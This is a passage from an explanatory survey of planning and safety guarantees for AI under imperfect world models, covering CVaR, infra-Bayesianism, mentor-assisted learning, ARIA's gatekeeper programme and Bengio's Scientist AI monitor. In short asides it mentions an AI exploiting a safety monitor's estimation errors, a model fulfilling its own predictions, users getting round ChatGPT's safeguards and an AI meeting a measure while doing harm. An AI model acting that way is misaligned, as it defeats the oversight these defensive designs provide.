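The results for the separate sports suggest that unfamiliarity was part of the reason. Tug-of-war problems from earlier psychology papers may have been in Llama's training data. The canoe races were new but had almost the same causal structure, and the language model alone fell further behind on them than on tug-of-war. It also tended to revise its estimates too much after a surprise, sometimes reversing those for two athletes after a single unexpected loss. In the biathlon, however, the two approaches matched people about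 equally well.

Wong and colleagues measured agreement with people, and the stories had no true answers, so these results do not establish that the programs give more accurate answers. The human data were also noisy. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the researchers did not test reasoning models, which they expected to do better both alone and when writing the programs, so the gap between the two approaches may have changed considerably.

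The programs also contained translation errors. In some canoe races, the winner depended on the team's average speed according to the background description, but the code did not calculate an average. In the third experiment, programs often failed to carry an injury forward to later matches until the researchers supplied code to handle the order of events. The system could recombine ideas from its example programs but had difficulty producing new ones.

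Writing a program for each situation lets the system include a detail that nobody anticipated, as long as the story mentions it or the language model retrieves it. If the story doesn't mention a strong crosswind and the language model doesn't retrieve it, the program will simulate the canoe race a thousand times without wind.

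## Planning with a model that may be wrong

Someone who plans a canoe race using a simulation without wind is relying on a model with an error in it. A planner can choose actions that should still work tolerably well if the model is wrong, instead of trying to remove every error.

### An adversary with a budget

Ordinary optimisation treats the numbers in a model as exact. The best plan often lies at the edge of what the model allows, so a small error in those numbers can make it fail. Robust optimisation gives each uncertain number a range and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result over those ranges.

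For example, suppose a van must drive along five roads, each of which takes 10 minutes without traffic and up to 30 with it. A train always makes the same trip in 80 minutes. If the adversary can delay the van on every road, the van takes 150 minutes, so the planner chooses the train. This is very cautious, because traffic seldom blocks all five roads at once. Dietterich describes the usual remedy, which is to limit the total change the adversary can make. With a budget of 20 minutes of delay, the van takes at most 70 minutes and is the better choice. The train is better only when the budget exceeds 30 minutes.

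Dietterich also points out that for the linear support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, adding a complexity penalty in training is equivalent to training against an adversary who can move the training examples. The weight on the penalty corresponds to how much the adversary can move them.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the average of all outcomes, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. A planner protecting an endangered species might use it because a plan can have a good average result even though the species goes extinct a quarter of the time. In one of Dietterich's examples, choosing the plan with the highest CVaR at α = 0.1 raised the average of the worst 10% of outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94, but made a very good result much less likely.

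Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that maximising CVaR also protects against errors in a model's probabilities. A plan's CVaR equals its expected payoff against an adversary who can multiply the probability of each step by some factor δ, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1 and that, along every path,

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

Suppose plan A yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while plan B always yields 7. At α = 0.5, the worst half of plan A's outcomes consists of the 10% that yield 0 and another 40% that yield 10, so their average is (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 8. Equivalently, the adversary can double the risk of failure from 10% to 20%, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. Plan A is therefore better than plan B. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of plan A's outcomes all yield 0, or equivalently the adversary can make failure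 certain, so plan B is better.

For any α of at least 0.1, plan A is worth 10 − 1/α, which is more than 7 if α is above one-third, so plan A is the better choice unless the true risk of failure could be more than three times the model's estimate.

The budget applies to the whole path, so the adversary cannot multiply the risk by the full 1/α at every step. Suppose a drone crashes only if it meets strong wind on both legs of a flight, and the model gives each leg an independent 10% chance of strong wind. The risk of a crash is 1%. With 1/α = 4, the adversary can raise this to 4%, for example by doubling the chance of strong wind on each leg. Quadrupling the chance on both legs would raise the risk of a crash to 16%, which the budget does not allow.

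### Outcomes with a probability of zero

The adversary can only multiply the probabilities the model assigns, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that these changes affect only events with nonzero probability.

CVaR protects against risks whose probabilities are moderately wrong in the model, but not against risks the model leaves out. Suppose plan B relies on a supplier whose bankruptcy would cost the planner 100, but the model doesn't include bankruptcy. Plan B's CVaR is then 7 at every α, and a cautious planner with α = 0.1 will choose it because it looks safe. If the true risk of bankruptcy is 10%, plan B's average payoff is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 100 = −3.7. Adding bankruptcy to the model with a probability of one in a million would hardly help, because at α = 0.1 the adversary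 could raise that probability only to one in 100,000.

### An error in the planning algorithm

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the plan with the highest CVaR, which plans one step at a time and tracks the current risk level. Other researchers adopted it, including for planning the movements of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) then proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can miss the best plan, however finely it divides the risk levels.

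The algorithm in effect lets the planner choose an action after seeing how the adversary has used its budget. A real planner must commit to a plan first, so the algorithm can overestimate what is achievable. The link between CVaR and model error still holds, and the step-by-step calculation still works for evaluating a fixed plan. Godbout and Durand found a case where no single policy of the kind this algorithm looks for is best at every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

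### Sets of probabilities

CVaR starts from a single probability distribution, while a credal set contains every distribution the planner considers possible, along with all mixtures of them. A common rule is to choose the plan whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. If all we know about plan A is that its risk of failure is between 5% and 40%, its worst expected payoff is 6, so we choose plan B. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring credal sets from several training sets and proves error bounds that generalise the classical ones for a single training set.

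Credal sets are useful because ordinary Bayesian reasoning can become very confident in a false hypothesis when the true one is missing. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on whether a coin has a 30% or a 70% chance of heads, but the coin is fair. After 100 tosses with 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the agent would favour the 70% hypothesis by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. It would then pay almost 70 pence for a bet that pays £1 on heads, although the bet is worth only 50 pence.

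An agent that plans for the worst case over every probability from 30% to 70% would pay at most 30 pence for the bet. It would not lose money on average, but it would turn down the bet at 40 pence, which is a good price.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel turned this idea into a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism. AXRP (2021), a podcast interview with Kosoy, describes the problem as how to act when the environment may not exactly match any hypothesis the agent can consider. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that this is the most realistic case, because the real world is so computationally complex. It also mentions agents that have to model themselves as part of their environment.

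In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set, so it can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, a delivery robot might hypothesise that a building's lifts always arrive within two minutes, and assume nothing about how people move in the corridors. The credal set contains every distribution that fits this description. If the claim about the lifts is right, the set contains the true distribution, even though the robot has no accurate model of the people. The full theory uses infradistributions, which generalise credal sets, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*.

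The agent starts with several such hypotheses and learns which to rely on. Its regret is the gap between its results and the worst-case result it could have guaranteed had it known the right hypothesis from the start. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It gives an algorithm with an upper bound on its regret, as well as lower bounds for the problem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports better worst-case results than standard reinforcement learning, though average results need not be better.

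A hypothesis that leaves a lot open is more likely to contain the truth, but its worst case may be so bad that a guarantee based on it is worthless. If the robot assumes nothing about people, for example, the worst case might be that someone blocks every corridor. If no hypothesis contains the truth, the guarantee no longer applies.

Computation is another difficulty. Dietterich notes that exact inference is generally intractable in credal networks, which represent credal sets over many variables. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computation for bandit problems.

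### Asking a mentor for help

An agent can also avoid some decisions by asking for help. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try every action and learn from the results, which assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose there are two untried buttons, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Without further information, the agent can only guess which to press. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor what to do.

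To ask less often over time, the agent must be able to reuse advice. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here μ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, s is the current situation, s′ is an earlier one, and L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing the advice adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

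The algorithm proposes an action based on the policies that have best matched the mentor so far. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor for help. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

Local generalisation alone does not prevent catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the others. The agent therefore has to guess in any section where it has not asked for help. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and together these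 risks make catastrophe almost certain.

A guarantee is possible if the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions can permanently change their surroundings, and proves that their average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

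The bound on the number of requests grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. When n is large, the bound falls very slowly as a share of steps. If we ignore the constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of steps when n = 1, but 53% when n = 10. With ten dimensions, reducing it to 3% would take about 10³³ steps.

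Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is like needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The anomaly detectors tested on insects and moths were far from perfect. The theorems also assume that the mentor always answers. They limit the total number of requests but not how many arrive at once, and Waymo's problem in the San Francisco power cut was that many requests arrived at once.

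### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a payoff of 0, or acts. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The payoff from acting is positive for the most familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If that payoff is 0.8 for the most familiar input and L is 0.5, it is at least 0.3 for an input at distance 1 but could be as low as −1.2 at distance 4.

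Liaw and Plaut proved that if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But if all the inputs are far from the familiar one, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero. The agent then has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile, and it learns nothing by abstaining.

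Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting in parts of that region where the results show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent will take more steps. The average shortfall approaches zero if the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which can include very unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee does not cover a distribution that changes along the way.

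### Planning with a causal model of the shift

An agent that knows how its environment might change can plan for those changes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a delivery rover that moves from a mild city to a place with different friction and visibility. The paper uses a causal version of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that acts over many steps without seeing the full state of its surroundings. In this version, a distribution shift is an intervention that changes the mechanisms behind some of the variables. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible shifts, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

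Suppose the rover starts with a 10% probability that the ground is icy, and its wheels slip on 5% of steps on dry ground and 60% on ice. One slip raises the probability of ice to 57%, and a second raises it to 94%. Suppose also that driving fast has a payoff of 10 on dry ground and 0 on ice, while driving slowly always has a payoff of 7. If p is the probability of ice, driving fast has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p), which falls below 7 once p exceeds 30%. The rover should therefore slow down after the first slip.

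On a graph against p, each plan's payoff is a straight line, and the payoff of the best plan follows whichever line is higher. This shape is called piecewise linear and convex, and many POMDP algorithms depend on it. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that the payoff keeps this shape when the shift is unknown, for any finite number of steps, so those algorithms still apply. Some other ways of representing uncertainty about the environment do not preserve it.

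The agent cannot always identify the shift, even if it knows the distributions before and after. For example, a coin's chance of heads may rise from 50% to 75% because something turns half the tails into heads, or because something turns half the heads into tails and all the tails into heads. The difference matters if a coin with a 20% chance of heads later replaces the original, because the first change would raise that chance to 60% and the second to 90%.

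Ceriscioli and Mohan's results are theoretical, and the designers have to supply the set of possible shifts. Suppose the rover's set contains only dry and icy ground, but it is slipping because a wheel is damaged. Each slip will then make the rover more confident that it is on ice.

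## Proposals for AI with safety guarantees based on a world model

Engineers can also use a model to check an AI system's actions before it takes them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three parts. A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

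The proofs about aircraft networks described earlier cover only the advice a network gives for certain inputs. With a world model, engineers can instead specify an outcome, such as two aircraft never coming within 500 feet of each other. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing can miss serious failures. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges collapsed during the 1870s, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

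The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Most disagreement about the approach is over whether anyone can meet this requirement.

### A certificate for a power grid

Balancing supply and demand on Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024), the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project that uses AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but grid operators will not adopt learned controllers that lack safety guarantees.

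Suppose a neural network decides when a large fleet of batteries should charge and discharge. The numbers in this example are invented. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops from its normal 50 Hz. The world model contains the equation

rate of fall = 50 × P / (2E)

where P is the lost power in megawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators in megajoules. It also contains three assumptions: a failure removes at most 1,800 MW, E is at least 150,000 MJ, and the batteries can replace the lost power within 1.5 seconds. The frequency then falls by at most 0.3 Hz per second.

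The specification is that the frequency must stay above 49.2 Hz. The verifier first has to prove that the neural network always keeps 1,800 MW of battery power in reserve. It then has to prove that this reserve is enough, for which it can use a barrier certificate. This is a quantity that starts on the safe side of a limit and that nothing in the model can push across it. Here, such a quantity is

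L = frequency − 0.3 × seconds until the batteries respond

If the frequency starts at 49.8 Hz or more, L starts at 49.35 Hz or more. Before the batteries respond, the frequency falls by at most 0.3 Hz per second, but the remaining waiting time also shrinks, so L cannot fall. Once the batteries respond, the frequency stops falling. The frequency is never below L, so it never reaches 49.2 Hz.

For harder problems, an AI system could search for a suitable quantity and a small, trusted program could check it, as Lean does with mathematical proofs.

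*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for an ARIA programme, describes certificates that include probabilities. For the grid, a certificate could state that if the frequency is at least 49.8 Hz and the batteries are charged at noon, the probability of a drop below 49.2 Hz before 12:30 is at most one in a million. That figure would depend on the model's estimate of how often failures exceed 1,800 MW. A specification can also compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a blackout caused by a storm does not count against the controller.

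### Grades for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety each would provide if engineers could build it. The table gives some of the grades.

| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
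| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a method that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

The highest grade for a world model, 5, is for approaches that use no world model and must instead meet the specification in every possible world. A verifier needs a grade of at least 8 to give a strong guarantee. Grade 8 requires a formula for how much the method has left uncovered when it is stopped. Without that formula, as at grade 6, an engineer who stops the method after an hour does not know how much is left.

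The power grid example would get 3 for its specification, a hand-written rule about one limited property, and 9 for its verifier. A high grade for one part does not make up for a low grade for another. For example, a perfect proof based on a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator, as with the proofs about artificial fog.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. Existing AI models would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs. If the verifier could not certify the main controller, a simpler backup would take over. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, wanted a demonstration in at least one area, such as power grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.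 He hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems.

By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI models for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

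The programme then changed its applications too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency dropped the planned second phase for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The agency had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the May 2026 plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*, that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

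Cybersecurity suits formal guarantees because the world model can consist mainly of the rules by which a program runs and a list of what an attacker can do. An earlier American programme, HACMS, built formally verified software that withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing the proofs took a lot of expert labour, much of which AI can now do. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints and adjust their goals as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

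The results for physical systems are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now working with industrial partners. The power grid project produced a method for coordinating large numbers of household devices within the network's limits. It also showed that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by adjusting their power use. PSAL Oxford does not describe either result as formally verified. ARIA's list of funded *Safeguarded AI* projects also includes 22 theory projects, one of them led by Vanessa Kosoy, the co-founder of infra-Bayesianism. By dropping the second phase, ARIA gave up its main test of whether a certified AI controller could outperform existing methods in a real physical system.

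### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is developing Scientist AI, a system whose world model consists of many competing theories. He is doing so through LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The planned system would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. For example, if another AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would do harm, and the action would not go ahead if that probability was too high.

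*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. It plans to label training data so that the model distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The model would then treat a post that calls a vaccine dangerous as evidence that someone made the claim, without assuming that the vaccine is dangerous.

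The design also requires consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on the Brazil team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A model could learn to do something similar if training rewarded it for predictions it had helped to fulfil. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive, but it does not ensure that the model's probabilities are right.

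### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from an imaginary committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one of them is correct. A majority vote could miss a danger if the correct member is in the minority. But if the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it will never underestimate the danger.

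In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others. The method therefore gives each theory a starting probability, called its prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

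true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The condition is that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. This result does not require the data to come from one fixed distribution, so it can cover distribution shift if the true theory describes the shift.

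Suppose three theories began with equal priors and now have these probabilities.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the theories' current probabilities, is 2.6%. With α = 0.04, the method keeps all three theories and gives an upper limit of 40%, which is valid with a probability of at least 88%. With α = 0.1, it drops theory C and the limit falls to 2%, but the guaranteed probability that the limit is valid falls to at least 70%.

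A realistic system would consider far more theories, so the prior probability of the true one might be tiny. If that prior is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below one in 20 million. The method would then keep even very improbable theories, and a single theory that predicts harm could block a harmless action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with 1,024 possible theories. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options to earn rewards, but the game ended in an explosion if any reward was too high. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was small, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

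The limit on acceptable risk also mattered. Even with a safeguard that used the true theory, many explosions occurred when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of causing one. At a 10% risk per action, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

The true theory was always one of the 1,024. The bound can fail without this assumption, as Bayesian reasoning about the coin failed when no hypothesis allowed for a fair coin. Suppose the truth is a theory D that nobody included, and that it gives the action a 90% chance of harm. The probabilities of A, B and C would still add up to 100%, and the method could still return a limit of 2%. Bengio and colleagues explain that with enough independent data from a fixed distribution, the probability would concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can come close by predicting everyday events well and still be wrong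 about a rare harm.

They suggest that future versions might use partial explanations, which would not require one theory that is right about everything. Another problem is that exact calculation takes too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

LawZero published a formal safety case for Scientist AI in mid-2026. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the intended product as an AI that monitors, evaluates and blocks other models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components at scale. By September, Canada and Germany had provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*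 (2026). The safety case was theoretical and the components were still in development, so LawZero probably did not yet have a complete Scientist AI.

### When the world model is wrong

A guarantee holds only if the world model is right about everything that matters to the specification. Suppose many rooftop solar systems switch off when the grid's frequency falls quickly, and the engineers did not know this. When an 1,800 MW power station fails, the grid then loses 3,600 MW in total. The frequency falls by 0.6 Hz per second and reaches 49.2 Hz after one second, before the batteries respond. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* notes that the approach requires a solution to "ontology", roughly the problem of deciding what kinds of things the model should contain.

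Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty and overestimate what could go wrong. The engineers could allow for a sudden loss of 3,600 MW from any cause. This would cover the solar systems even if nobody had thought of them, because they affect the grid through a quantity already in the model. But it would be expensive, since the batteries would need twice the reserve and have to respond in under a second. It also would not help if an attacker falsified the frequency readings, because the model assumes they are correct.

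A monitor can also compare what happens with what the model predicts. A fall of 0.6 Hz per second is faster than the original model allows, so a backup controller could immediately disconnect some customers to protect the rest. This works only if the error shows up in time and a safe response exists. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous. Even stopping the car can cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco.

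Guarantees can also cover a limited period. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each step lasts half an hour and ε is 0.1%. The guarantee is then about 95% for a day but practically zero for a year. Repeating the proof every day gives engineers a chance to correct the model, but does not by itself reduce the risk over the year. Engineers also have to estimate ε from evidence outside the model, and past accuracy is a poor guide to ε when conditions change.

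AI can help people write better models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions disagree. This has become much more practical since 2024. The engineers might well have learned about the solar systems from an AI system if someone had already documented how those systems behave. AI is less likely to help with something nobody has discovered. Ammann adds that as AI takes over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still need to audit. The thousands of lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups suggest that this could be a lot of work.

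Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is not very convincing, because an agent only needs to be accurate about things that affect its own goals. It can also be competent while ignoring rare outcomes, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues allows, and a safety guarantee may depend on those outcomes.

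They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are useful because regulators and the public can challenge them. But real-world trials have an advantage over proofs, because they expose a system to things that nobody thought to include in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend using testing and formal guarantees together.

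### Tasks that suit a formal guarantee

The case for guarantees is strongest for software. When an AI translates a program into another language, for example, the specification can require both versions to behave the same way. Even here, the world model can omit something important. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

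Some physical systems are also suitable. In the original plan, Dalrymple looked for tasks where scientists already understand the process, can measure it in enough detail and can predict it without knowing the starting conditions very precisely. Grid frequency meets these conditions well, but a drug supply chain meets them only partly, because a new epidemic could change demand in ways that past records do not show.

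People are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This could work for a car near a pedestrian, because a person can physically move only so far in a second. There is no comparable limit on how someone might react to a chatbot's advice. Whether the advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could specify something easier to measure, but a powerful AI might satisfy the measure while doing harm.

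Biology raises similar difficulties. Even with a perfect model of physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans without detailed information about human cells. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a medical AI whose specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and whose world model is a model of the human body. That specification describes what doctors want, but it is far from formal.

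A narrower biological task can be feasible. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, but not that it will never make a dangerous sequence, because nobody can reliably predict the effects of every new sequence. Scientist AI might recognise some dangerous sequences that are not on the list, but its bound would cover a new kind of pathogen only if one of its theories already described the danger correctly.
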